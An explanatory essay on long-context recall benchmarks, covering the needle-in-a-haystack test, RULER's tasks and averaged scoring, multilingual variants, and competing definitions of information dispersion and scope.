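# Long-context recall benchmarks and information dispersion: what RULER scores show and what they miss

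## How tests of long inputs work, and what it would mean for them to overstate ability

Long-context benchmarks test how well language models handle very long inputs, such as a novel, several years of a company's accounts, or the source code of a large piece of software. In the simplest of these tests, the tester hides one fact in a long document and asks the model for it. The best models now almost never fail at this. Researchers report much weaker results on tasks where the needed information is spread throughout the document and the answer runs to pages, and some conclude that the simple tests overstate models' ability. Whether they are right depends on what the tests measure and on what "overstate" means, which can be at least three different things.

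### Tokens and context windows

Models handle text in tokens, chunks that can be as small as one character or as large as a whole word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words in Gemini models. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, input and output together. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the far larger body of text the model was trained on.

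Context windows typically held 512 to 2,048 tokens from 2017 to 2019, and windows of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens were common by 2023, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. In late 2023, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window, and Anthropic doubled the limit for its Claude models to 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words according to its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. By 2026, windows of a million tokens had become ordinary. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Context Length* that both closed models and open-weight ones (those whose parameters anyone can download) now reach that size.

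Input and output share the window, but the limit on output is much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for one of the strongest current models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The four current Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a window of a million tokens and the same output limit. By Google's conversion of tokens to novels, such a model can take in six or more novels and write about one.

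A model with a large context window can take in a long document, but it may not be able to use what is on page 400. In 2023, developers and their customers had no quick way to find out. Someone has to read a 150,000-word document to write good questions about it, and the resulting test works at only one length. If the document is a well-known book, the model may also answer from its training without using the input. A script can generate tests that avoid most of these problems. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for using artificial material in *RULER*, a set of synthetic long-input tests from NVIDIA. The tester controls the length, and the model can rely less on prior knowledge.

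### One needle in one haystack

*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), published as code in November 2023, puts a random statement (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack) and prompts the model to retrieve it. It repeats this for many text lengths and needle positions.

Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, ran the test on nine models and printed one of their items. The haystack is a series of essays by the investor Paul Graham. To place the needle halfway through 32,000 tokens of text, for example, a script joins essays until the model's own token counter reaches about 32,000, then inserts the needle at a sentence break near the midpoint. The needle is "PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A" (a Series A is an early round of investment in a startup). In the printed example, it appears just before a remark comparing work on your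 own projects to skating. An instruction before the essays tells the model to use only the information provided, and a question after them asks what PistachioAI received before its Series A.

A correct answer more or less repeats the needle. Machlab and Battle had another model, GPT-4 Turbo, grade each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely accurate), and they report the total as a percentage of the maximum. Because the lowest grade is 1, a model that never found the needle would still score 20%.

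The item makes the answer easy to find. The question contains nearly every word of the needle except the answer, the surrounding text is unrelated, and the company presumably appears nowhere else in the essays. Machlab and Battle deliberately worded their questions to make extraction "near-trivial", so that a failure would point to the length of the text or the position of the needle.

A single item shows very little, so the test uses a grid of text lengths and needle depths. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the first two grids. For GPT-4, he combined 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 15 depths from the top of the document to the bottom. For Claude 2.1, he used 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths, or 1,225 combinations, with the depths bunched towards the two ends of the document. Each cell's colour shows how well the model did there, so a weak region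 appears as a patch. In long texts, GPT-4 began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as the text grew.

### Why the scores went to 100%

Some of those early failures had little to do with the model's ability to find the sentence. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) records that Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's own version of the test, and 98% after Anthropic made its reply begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The Decoder reported Anthropic's explanation that it had trained the model not to answer when a document gave too little support for an answer. A stray sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in the middle of a legal text looks like that kind of thin support, so the model could find the sentence but did not use it to answer.

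Machlab and Battle found a related effect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% with the PistachioAI needle but 68.2% with a needle from Kamradt's test, a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Its wrong answers were ordinary sightseeing advice about the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz. With the same sentence rewritten about an invented town, it scored 93.7%. A very high score therefore depends partly on choosing a needle that doesn't compete with what the model learned in training.

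Other failures were real, and training removed many of them. Machlab and Battle compared two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The first scored 40.9% on the invented-town needle, not far above the 20% floor. The second scored 94.8% with the same number of parameters. Its developers had trained the base model on windows of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000 and changed parts of the architecture that handle position and attention. Machlab and Battle could not tell which of these changes raised the score.

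In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues found that almost all of the 17 models they examined had nearly perfect accuracy on the plain needle test. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that all three models in a new series, including the smallest, retrieved the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. OpenAI had trained them specifically to attend to information across the whole window. By then the test was saturated, meaning that it could still identify a model that fails at long lengths but could not distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that few real-world tasks are as straightforward as retrieving "a single, obvious needle answer".

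### Three things "overstate" can mean

People who say that recall scores overstate ability often mean different things, and evidence that would settle one claim may be irrelevant to another.

The most common complaint is that people infer too much from the score. When a model finds a planted sentence 99% of the time, they conclude that it handles long documents well in general. Hsieh and colleagues object to this inference, saying the needle test is indicative of only "a superficial form of long-context understanding". Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has some interest in long inputs working badly, similarly objected in a 2025 report that near-perfect needle scores encourage people to assume models perform uniformly at any input length.

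To tell whether a long input lowers a model's score, one needs to run the same task with a short input and a long one, then measure how much the score drops. Comparing 99% on recall with 50% on some other long task isn't enough, because the other task may simply be harder. A model that is bad at addition, for example, will add badly whether the figures are spread across 500 pages or written on one line.

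A second complaint is that a model's window, or the longest text at which it passes a needle test, exceeds the length at which it works well. Hsieh and colleagues distinguish a model's claimed length from its effective length, the longest input at which it still scores above a fixed threshold. *Mixing Matters* (2026), a comparison of model architectures on question answering, similarly concludes that "available context length and effective evidence use are different properties". *MUDDLE* (2026), a study of document reading amid distractors, treats it as established in its background section that nominal windows "overstate usable capacity", but it relies on work from 2024, including RULER, so it adds no independent confirmation. Anthropic, which sells such models, also warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, and calls this "context rot".

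A model's effective length depends on the task and the pass mark. The same model can have an effective length of a million tokens for finding PistachioAI and a much shorter one for something harder. RULER corrects the lengths suggested by the plain needle test, but its own lengths may be too generous for tasks harder than the ones it includes.

The last complaint is that recall scores may not rank models correctly for other tasks. Someone choosing between models may not care what 99% means in absolute terms, as long as the model with the higher recall score is also better for the job. Suppose three models score 99, 97 and 95 on a recall test. If they score 60, 50 and 40 respectively at turning a long web page into a table, the recall scores are a poor guide to how well each will do, but they still rank the models correctly. If they instead score 40, 50 and 60, a buyer who picks the model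 with the highest recall score gets the worst of the three for this task. If all three score 100 on recall, as leading models now do with a single needle, the scores can't help the buyer choose between them.

### The argument in premises

The case against recall tests usually runs the complaints together. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, a benchmark of tasks with long structured outputs, give one of the clearer versions. With its last step made explicit, the argument goes like this:

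1. Models score high on recall tasks.
2. Those tasks need only a few passages of the input, and the passages are easy to find.
3. Many real tasks need dispersed information, meaning information that is hard to find because it is scattered or obscured, and they need a long output.
4. Models score much lower on tasks of that kind.
5. Dispersion, and not something else, explains the difference.

If all five hold, recall scores overstate ability in the first sense, and we know why. The ranking of models could still carry over perfectly, so we need separate evidence on whether it does.

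Nobody seriously disputes the first premise for the plain needle test, subject to the effects of wording described above, but it becomes less secure as the recall task gets harder. The second premise is also safe for a single needle but contested beyond that. RULER includes tasks in which the model receives a long list of words and must return the most frequent ones. Hsieh and colleagues included these tasks because the relevant information takes up a much larger share of the input. Some of RULER's needle tasks also surround the right needle with similar ones. Ye and colleagues nevertheless class RULER among the benchmarks without high dispersion. The two groups may disagree only about what "dispersion" means, not about the tasks, since evidence spread throughout the input is plentiful but not hard to find.

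The third premise sounds like common sense, and its support is mostly examples. Ye and colleagues give the example of a web agent, a program that gathers information across many pages while producing a long record of its actions. OpenAI writes that users often need a model to find several pieces of information and relate them to one another. The premise joins two demands, scattered evidence and long output, that don't always occur together. A lawyer looking for two conflicting clauses in different contracts has scattered evidence but needs only a one-sentence answer. One LongProc task, translating informal program descriptions into C++ line by line, requires long output, but each line depends mainly on the matching line of the input.

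This matters for the fourth and fifth premises. The fourth is a claim about measurements, and it is still unclear how much of a low score is due to the scoring rule. Some of the long-output tasks give credit only when the entire output is correct, which is a far stricter standard than grading one sentence from 1 to 5.

The fifth premise is the most contested, and the argument depends on it if the remedy is a test with more dispersion. The design of LongProc gives some reason to doubt it. In one task, the model tracks where a character in a story believes an object is as people and objects move between rooms. At the hardest level, the input averages about 4,100 tokens and the required output about 7,900. That input would have barely fit into a small context window in 2023, so a model that fails here is not failing because the facts are scattered through a very long text. The length of the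 output and the reasoning at each step are at least as plausible as causes.

Qin and colleagues treat dispersion as one of several properties that can make a long input difficult, alongside how much of the text is needed and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. They describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects, which is weaker than what the fifth premise requires. Scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to dispersion. In the San Francisco needle example, GPT-4 Turbo lost 32 points between two tests with the same essays, the same range of lengths and positions, and a single needle in each.

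## What RULER measures and how its score is built

RULER goes beyond the needle-in-a-haystack test with 13 tasks, which Hsieh and colleagues group into four categories, namely retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. But eight of the 13 are versions of the needle test, and the headline score is a plain average of all 13, so a model can score well while doing badly at the tasks that need more than retrieval.

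### The 13 tasks

A script generates all the inputs. In the retrieval tasks, every needle has the same form, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and a question at the end asks for the magic number for "long-context". Three of these tasks use a single needle. The haystack is either Paul Graham's essays or a few repeated filler sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), and the value is either a seven-digit number or a random 32-digit identifier.

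Three more tasks, known as multi-key retrieval, add needles that the model has to ignore. In the easiest, the essays also contain magic numbers for three other words. A model asked for the number for "long-context" must return 12345, not 54321, which is the number for "large-model". In the two harder tasks, the whole input consists of magic-number sentences instead of essays. There are thousands of these sentences at the longest lengths, and only one contains the requested keyword. In the hardest task, the keyword and the value are both 32-digit identifiers.

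The last two retrieval tasks require the model to return four numbers, all planted for the same word in one task and each for a different word in the other.

Variable tracking is RULER's only multi-hop tracing task. The script scatters a chain of assignments through filler text, such as "VAR X1 = 12345", then "VAR X2 = X1", then "VAR X3 = X2". The model has to name every variable with the value 12345. Hsieh and colleagues intend this as a minimal version of following a person whom a text refers to in different ways. In the standard setting, the only variables outside a solved example at the start are the five in the chain, so a model can get full marks by listing every variable without tracing the assignments. Hsieh and colleagues also tested one model with several chains at once, which prevents this, but the standard 13 tasks don't include that version.

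The two aggregation tasks depend on word counts. In common-word extraction, the model reads a long numbered list in which ten words appear 30 times each and all the others three times each, and it must name the ten. The script lengthens the list by adding more of the rare words. The ten answers always fill 300 places, so they make up a smaller share of a longer list.

In frequent-word extraction, the model reads a text of made-up words and dots and must name the three most common words. The word frequencies follow a Zeta distribution, in which the word of rank *k* makes up a share *k*<sup>−α</sup>/ζ(α) of the text. With the standard setting of α = 2, ζ(α) is about 1.64. The dots have the first rank and make up about 61% of the text. The three correct words make up about 15%, 7% and 4%, and the most common wrong word about 2.4%. In a text of 10,000 items, the third correct word appears about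 380 times and the most common wrong word about 243 times. These shares are the same at every length, so a model could succeed by estimating word frequencies instead of counting exactly.

For question answering, Hsieh and colleagues took two existing sets of questions about short passages, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and hid the right paragraphs among others from the same set. A SQuAD question can be answered from one paragraph, while a HotpotQA question needs facts from more than one. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, the model might need one paragraph that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. The question may share few words with the paragraph that answers it, which makes the paragraph harder to find than a magic number. But both sets are public and deal with real facts, so a model can sometimes answer from its training.

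Hsieh and colleagues chose the 13 tasks from 18 candidates. They ran eight open models on all 18 at several lengths and grouped the tasks by how closely their scores moved together. The tasks fell into the same four categories, which is some evidence that the categories measure different things. They then dropped tasks that nearly duplicated another in the same category. They preferred tasks that most models could do at 4,000 tokens, so that any effect of length would show up as a drop.

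### How an answer earns credit

Each model answers 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, for a total of 39,000 examples. A program checks whether the target string appears in the output. If there are several targets, the model gets credit for the share it finds, so naming eight of the ten common words scores 80%. Extra wrong words don't lower the score. This is more lenient than tests that give credit only when the whole output is correct.

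The prompt also helps the model by ending with the beginning of the answer, for example "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", so the model only has to continue. Hsieh and colleagues added this prefix to stop models from refusing or giving explanations. Anthropic used much the same technique with Claude 2.1.

The prefix is a poor fit for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. NVIDIA's *Long-context* documentation page warns that the prefix may not work for them, or for chat models in general, and offers a version without it. *LoongRL* (2025), which trains models to reason over long inputs, omits the prefix when evaluating reasoning models and allows them up to 8,192 output tokens.

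These choices can change the result a lot. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested models with ordinary chat prompts and an instruction to reason. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 95.7 at 4,000 tokens and 42.2 at 128,000, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had found 95.5 and 77.0. The prompt may not be the only difference between the two set-ups, but the 35-point gap at 128,000 tokens means that RULER scores from different papers aren't safely comparable. Hsieh and colleagues list as a limitation that they did only preliminary tests of how sensitive the scores are to prompt wording.

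### How the average hides a weak category

Hsieh and colleagues work out a model's effective length using a pass mark of 85.6, the average score of Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and 4,000 tokens was its full context window.

Suppose a model scores 100 on each of the eight retrieval tasks, 95 on variable tracking, 40 on each of the two aggregation tasks and 70 on each of the two question-answering tasks. Its total is 800 + 95 + 80 + 140 = 1,115, an average of 85.8 over the 13 tasks. The model passes, even though it finds only 40% of the words it should in the aggregation tasks.

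Real models come close to this. The table puts the imaginary model beside three results from Hsieh and colleagues, all of which pass.

| Model and input length | Retrieval (8 tasks) | Tracking (1) | Aggregation (2) | Question answering (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 100 | 95 | 40 | 70 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K tokens | 99.6 | 98.8 | 54.1 | 65.8 | 87.4 |
| GLM4 9B, 64K tokens | 97.3 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 86.7 |
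| GPT-4, 64K tokens | 90.9 | 100.0 | 90.1 | 61.6 | 87.0 |

GPT-4 and GLM4, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, have almost the same average RULER score at 64,000 tokens. GPT-4 is 32 points better at aggregation and GLM4 is six points better at retrieval, but retrieval counts four times as much in the average, so the two differences nearly cancel out. The aggregation gap would still matter to someone who needs a model to tally items across a long document.

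Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.0 on the two aggregation tasks at 4,000 tokens but 43 points lower at 32,000, so the difficulty of counting alone doesn't explain its low score. Its retrieval score fell by 0.3 over the same range. Comparing scores on the same tasks at different lengths can show an effect of length, which here is large for aggregation and absent for retrieval. In question answering, the model already scored only 74.1 at 4,000 tokens, so most of its shortfall at 32,000 has little to do with length.

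Hsieh and colleagues also calculate an effective length for each category, using Llama-2-7B's score in that category as the pass mark. Llama 3.1 8B gets 64,000 tokens for both retrieval and tracking, 8,000 for aggregation and 128,000 for question answering. The question answering figure looks impressive only because the pass mark is low, at 49.7. Llama 3.1 8B's overall effective length is 32,000, which matches none of the four category figures.

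If each category counted equally, Llama 3.1 8B would fail at 32,000 tokens instead of passing, with a score of 79.6 against a pass mark of 80.3 calculated the same way. There's no obvious reason to prefer either equal weights or RULER's own, which give retrieval 8/13 of the total.

Even the pass mark is a little uncertain. The category scores that Hsieh and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B average 87.2 over the 13 tasks, not the 85.6 used as the pass mark. With a pass mark of 87.2, GPT-4's effective length would fall from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, because it scored 87.0 at 64,000. A cut-off turns a small difference in score into a twofold difference in length, so it's better to look at the scores themselves.

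A more recent example comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which describes a memory design that lets existing models work on very long inputs. With the memory, Llama 3.1 8B's average score at 128,000 tokens was one point higher than with ordinary attention over the whole input. Its scores were about ten points higher on the two tasks that require retrieving four values at once, but lower on variable tracking and on one of the question-answering tasks, and the average alone doesn't show those losses.

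RULER reports one score for each length and task, regardless of where the evidence appears in the context. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not break down results by depth, as the original needle test does.

### What models scored in 2024

The 17 models in the 2024 comparison all had a claimed context window of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten scored above the pass mark at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was still above it at 128,000 tokens, with a score of 94.4, down from 96.7 at 4,000. Over the same range, GPT-4 fell from 96.6 to 81.2, Llama 3.1 70B from 96.5 to 66.6, and Qwen2 72B from 96.9 to 53.7. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among these four models grew from 0.4 points at 4,000 tokens to 40.7 at 128,000.

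LWM, an open model with a claimed window of a million tokens, is the clearest case of a misleading needle score. It found the plain needle 100% of the time at every length up to 128,000 tokens, but its RULER average was 82.3 at 4,000 tokens, below the pass mark, and 65.0 at 128,000. Part of the gap between the two scores at 128,000 tokens comes from tasks it couldn't do well even in a short text, and part comes from the 17-point drop as the text grew.

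Hsieh and colleagues ranked the models twice, once giving more weight to short inputs and once to long ones. Qwen2 72B came fourth in the first ranking and ninth in the second, so a claim that one model is better than another on RULER is incomplete without the input lengths.

The RULER paper also examines Yi-34B's errors, using inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and harder settings than the standard ones. When the whole haystack consisted of competing needles, the model's retrieval score at 256,000 tokens was about 40 points lower than with few distractors, and it often returned a value located near the correct one. When it had to return several values for one word, it often repeated some and left out others. In common-word extraction at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was a string copied from the solved example in the prompt. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with words like "the" and "a",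 which are common in English but not in the list.

These failures have different causes. Picking the wrong needle is a retrieval failure, while copying the solved example suggests that the model was no longer doing the task at all. In that case, its score is weak evidence of whether it can count.

### What models score now

Strong open models now score close to the maximum on the original test. LLM Reference's RULER leaderboard (2026), which collects scores from developers' model cards, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super at 96.8 at 128,000 tokens, higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in 2024. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores 97.5 at 4,000 tokens, 92.7 at 128,000 and 86.6 at 256,000, so its effective length is at least 256,000 tokens by the 2024 rule.

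Smaller models still have room to improve. Whitecross and Rahimi trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy passages from the input word for word while it reasons. Its RULER score at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.8 to 82.9, although none of the training examples was longer than about 10,000 tokens. Instella-MoE, an open model that uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token, averages 79.4 at lengths up to 64,000 tokens, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). An earlier checkpoint averaged 83.9, and the developers attribute the drop to a later stage of training on science and mathematics. Comparing checkpoints is a sensible way to use RULER, because it can reveal when training for one purpose weakens another ability.

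Question answering hasn't improved nearly as much as retrieval. *Merlin* (2026), which presents a tool for removing duplicate text from prompts, uses three RULER tasks to check that the tool does no harm. Before any text was removed, a Gemini model scored 100 on the hardest multi-key task at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On the HotpotQA task, a Claude model scored 76 and 74 at the same two lengths, and GPT-5.1 scored 76 at the shorter one. Each score comes from only 50 questions, so one question is worth two points. In 2024, GPT-4 had already averaged 78 on the two question-answering tasks at 8,000 tokens. Inputs of this length are very short for current models, so they can probably find the right paragraphs. Some of the missing points probably reflect the questions themselves, or correct answers in words that the string check doesn't recognise. If so, every model's RULER average has a ceiling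 somewhat below 100 for reasons unrelated to input length.

### Harder and multilingual versions

*RULERv2*, a successor from 2025, progresses from basic retrieval to harder problems in three areas: retrieval among competing needles, retrieval of several values, and question answering over many documents. All 31 models it covers get worse as the input grows. In NVIDIA's published scores, GPT-4.1 averages 91.2 at 8,000 tokens and 75.2 at a million, despite its perfect score on the single-needle test. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning falls from 91.3 to 77.0, and an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters falls from 87.3 to 36.1. None of these was still a leading model at the end of 2026, but the results show that a model with a perfect needle score can still get substantially worse at somewhat harder retrieval as the input grows.

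In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 26 languages. Their benchmark, ONERULER, has seven tasks, five kinds of needle retrieval and two versions of common-word extraction. They hired native speakers or recruited volunteers to translate the instructions, and hid the needles in a book in each language. There are 50 examples for each task, language and length, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

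Listing the most common words was by far the hardest task. The models averaged 36.4% in English with the same word counts as in RULER. In the harder version, the ten most common words appear 20 times each and the others ten times each, and no model scored above 1%.

These numbers are much lower than RULER's aggregation scores, but Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it has all ten words, whereas RULER gives credit for each one. If errors are independent, a model that gets each word right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time, and one that gets each word right 60% of the time will get all ten right 0.6% of the time. A model that scores 36.4% could therefore still identify most of the common words, and one that scores near zero could still find some. Kim and colleagues confirm that the models often found some of the words. They also designed the harder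 version to be difficult even in short inputs, so failing it isn't evidence of a problem with long ones.

Reasoning models also had trouble finishing within the output limit. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, used all 10,000 output tokens on almost every common-word example without giving an answer, and its output was sometimes longer than the input. Kim and colleagues left these cases out of the accuracy figures. The result probably depends heavily on the limit, because when o3-mini did finish, it was nearly perfect on the easier version of the 8,000-token lists.

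Kim and colleagues changed the needle tasks by telling models to answer "none" if the text didn't contain the requested number. At 128,000 tokens this lowered accuracy by 32%, even where the needle was present, and o3-mini in particular often answered "none" when it should have given a number. RULER's answer prefix, "The special magic number is", prevents this mistake because it implies that the number exists. Users often don't know whether a document contains what they're looking for, so RULER's retrieval scores are for an easier question than the one many users would ask.

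Scores also varied by language. On needle tasks with 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. On the single-needle task, the gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. The test used a different book for each language, so the ranking may partly reflect the books. The widening gap is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that a near-perfect score in English may not carry over to a language such as Swahili.

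### Is RULER a fair target?

RULER is an odd example of a recall test that overstates ability, because Hsieh and colleagues built it to show that the needle test does this. Their paper provides some of the better evidence, including LWM's perfect needle scores and Llama 3.1 8B's collapse on word counting.

The RULER paper describes the benchmark as a set of "convenient behavioral checks" and says it should not be preferred over more realistic tests, such as NoCHA, which uses whole novels. Variable tracking and word counting were meant to stand in for real tasks such as summarising, but there were no easily scored realistic tasks to check this against. The paper also warns that a high score at 4,000 tokens doesn't show perfect ability on short texts, since the tasks were chosen because models could already do them at that length.

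RULER tests more than recall, but its average score mostly reflects retrieval. Eight of its 13 tasks test retrieval, and arguably a ninth does too, because a model can pass the standard variable-tracking task by listing every variable. Hsieh and colleagues report the average in the main table and the category scores, including those for aggregation, in an appendix. Developers who quote only the average at 128,000 tokens are mostly reporting how well their models find planted facts. There is a good case that this figure tells us little about harder work on long documents.

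## What dispersion and scope mean

RULER's scripts scatter needles, variables and common words throughout its inputs, yet Ye and colleagues class it among the benchmarks without high dispersion. Whether they are right depends on the definition of "dispersion". Some researchers use the word for how hard the needed information is to find, and others for how far apart its pieces are. Distance is much easier to measure, but a task can have high dispersion in one sense and low dispersion in the other.

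### Two questions about a long task

In their position paper *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) object to describing long tasks by length alone. Two tasks with equally long inputs can have little in common. Finding a company's 2015 earnings in a financial report requires locating one number, while summarising a book requires picking out the important events from everything else in it. Goldman and colleagues therefore also describe a task by its dispersion (which they also call "diffusion"), meaning how hard it is to find the information the task needs, and its scope, meaning how much of that information there is.

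They define dispersion comparatively. Of two similar tasks, the information is harder to find in the one where it is more obscured, more sparse or less redundant. Wording or context can obscure a fact, as when a report gives this year's profit only as "double last year's". Information is sparse when a lot of unneeded text surrounds it, and redundant when it appears in several places. A reader who misses one mention of a detective's name in a novel will soon see another, but a contract may state a deadline only once.

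Scope is the smallest amount of information needed to solve the task. Goldman and colleagues don't specify the unit, which could be tokens, sentences or table cells.

They illustrate the two ideas with questions about Wikipedia's article on New York City. Finding the city's estimated population requires one easily located snippet, so both scope and dispersion are low. Counting the article's syllables requires the entire text but no searching, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Determining whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires snippets from two places, which raises dispersion somewhat. The hardest question, what makes the city prominent on the world stage, is high on both, presumably because relevant facts are spread throughout the article and aren't labeled as such.

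Goldman and colleagues surveyed existing benchmarks and found few tasks like that last one. Most were demanding on no more than one axis, and the tasks that used the whole input were artificial and required little searching.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) applied the definition point by point in *CRAwLeR*, a bachelor's thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen. The thesis presents a search test built from Danish and Polish laws. In their example, the question is who can reclaim their costs if a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The passage with the answer grants repayment to the police "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) mentions training and fault. They rate the test high on sparsity, because the relevant passages are a small part of each law, and high on obscurity, because neither passage is enough without the other.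 In the items they checked, they also found no restatements of the relevant information. Scope is low, since most questions have a single short target.

These ratings are reasonable, but Jalocha and Michelsen were rating their own test and wanted it to qualify as a genuine long-context task. They concede that a simple pattern search can find an explicit cross-reference, and a stricter judge might say that such a reference is barely hidden.

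Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy rests on intuitive descriptions. They call difficulty of finding and quantity of information "vague terms" that need a specific family of tasks to make them concrete. They deliberately kept the definitions informal so that other researchers could adapt them.

This vagueness can make it circular to explain low scores by dispersion. If "dispersed" means "hard to find", the main evidence that information was dispersed is the low score itself. Goldman and colleagues come close to this circularity with scope, because they accept any measure that reliably captures difficulty for an established solver. A non-circular explanation needs a measure of dispersion that can be calculated from the text and the question before any model tries the task.

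### Where RULER's tasks fall

An appendix to the same paper classifies dozens of benchmarks as high or low on each axis and treats RULER's tasks separately. The table applies these labels to RULER's 13 standard tasks.

| RULER tasks | Number of tasks | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle to return, with or without competing needles | 6 | low | low |
| Question answering from one paragraph (SQuAD) | 1 | low | low |
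| Four needles to return | 2 | low | high |
| Variable tracking | 1 | low | high |
| Question answering from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 1 | low | high |
| Common-word and frequent-word extraction | 2 | inconsistent | inconsistent |

The paper classifies the word-counting tasks inconsistently. The appendix seems to list both as low in scope and high in dispersion, but the main text gives common-word extraction as an example of a task that uses the entire input and has low dispersion.

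Both descriptions are defensible because they depend on what counts as the needed information. Suppose the ten common words take up 300 of the list's 30,000 entries, or 1%. If only those entries count as evidence, the evidence is scarce and scattered. But a reader can't tell that a word is common without comparing it with the others. If that makes every entry evidence, there is nothing to search for. The second view fits the task better because the difficulty is in the counting.

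Even then, "the entire input" is an overstatement. No other word appears more than three times in the whole list, so the ten most common words can be identified with certainty once each has appeared four times. If the words are in random order, this happens within the first 30% of the list about 90% of the time, since each common word appears nine times on average in that portion. The minimum information needed for the task is therefore hard to determine even in a script-generated test.

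If both counting tasks have low dispersion, then Ye and colleagues' description of RULER holds for nine of its 13 tasks, but for two unrelated reasons. The model needs only one passage in seven of them, while in the counting tasks it needs most of the text, none of which is hard to find. A test with harder-to-find evidence would be a harder version of those seven tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily measure what the counting tasks do.

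Goldman and colleagues rate the other four tasks as high in dispersion, and here they do disagree with Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues seem to have the better case on the tasks with four needles. The question names the words that go with the magic numbers, so the model has to do an easy search four times. The appendix has only two levels of dispersion, so it puts these tasks in the same group as DocFinQA, a set of questions about full-length financial reports.

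The label "low" is also too broad. It applies both to a single needle in Paul Graham's essays and to a needle among thousands of near-identical ones, even though Yi-34B lost about 40 points when competing needles filled the haystack. Such distractors make information harder to find and could count as a form of obscurity, but the definition doesn't mention them.

Hsieh and colleagues refer readers to this taxonomy for a fuller discussion, but they treat difficulty within RULER as a function of the input's signal-to-noise ratio and the number of tokens the model has to output. The signal-to-noise ratio is close to sparsity. Output length has no counterpart in dispersion or scope, which both describe the input, so a task can be low on both axes and still require pages of output.

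### Formulas for scope and position

Qin and colleagues replaced the informal definitions with formulas. Someone first marks the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. Let *L* be the length of the document in tokens, *S* the total length of the evidence passages, and *H* the distance from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Then:

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

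The second formula gives the share of non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. "Positional dispersion" is a better name for it because it depends only on where the evidence is.

Suppose a document of 100,000 tokens has three evidence passages of 200 tokens each, starting at tokens 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The evidence totals 600 tokens, so scope is 0.6%. The span from the start of the first passage to the end of the last is 80,200 tokens, of which 79,600 are not evidence. The whole document has 99,400 non-evidence tokens, so positional dispersion is 79,600 / 99,400, or about 0.80. If the passages instead start at 50,000, 50,300 and 50,600, scope is still 0.6%, but the span is 800 tokens, of which 200 are not evidence, and positional dispersion falls to about 0.002.

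A single passage always scores 0, wherever it is. If the evidence reaches from the first token to the last with other text in between, the score is 1. In all other cases, the score depends only on the two outermost passages. In the first example, moving the middle passage anywhere between the other two, or removing it, would leave the score at 0.80.

When *n* short passages fall at random places in a long text, their positional dispersion averages (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1). RULER's tasks with four needles would average about 0.60, and the five assignments in variable tracking about 0.67. A single needle has a dispersion of 0, even among thousands of competing needles. In LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions that Qin and colleagues assembled from existing benchmarks, 11% of questions have all their evidence in one block. The median dispersion of the rest is 0.39, between the averages for two and three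 randomly placed passages.

The same formula suggests why scope and positional dispersion tend to rise together. Each extra passage adds to the evidence and will often widen the span, which explains part of their 0.55 correlation (on a logarithmic scale) in LURCH. This correlation makes it harder to tell which of the two is responsible when scores fall.

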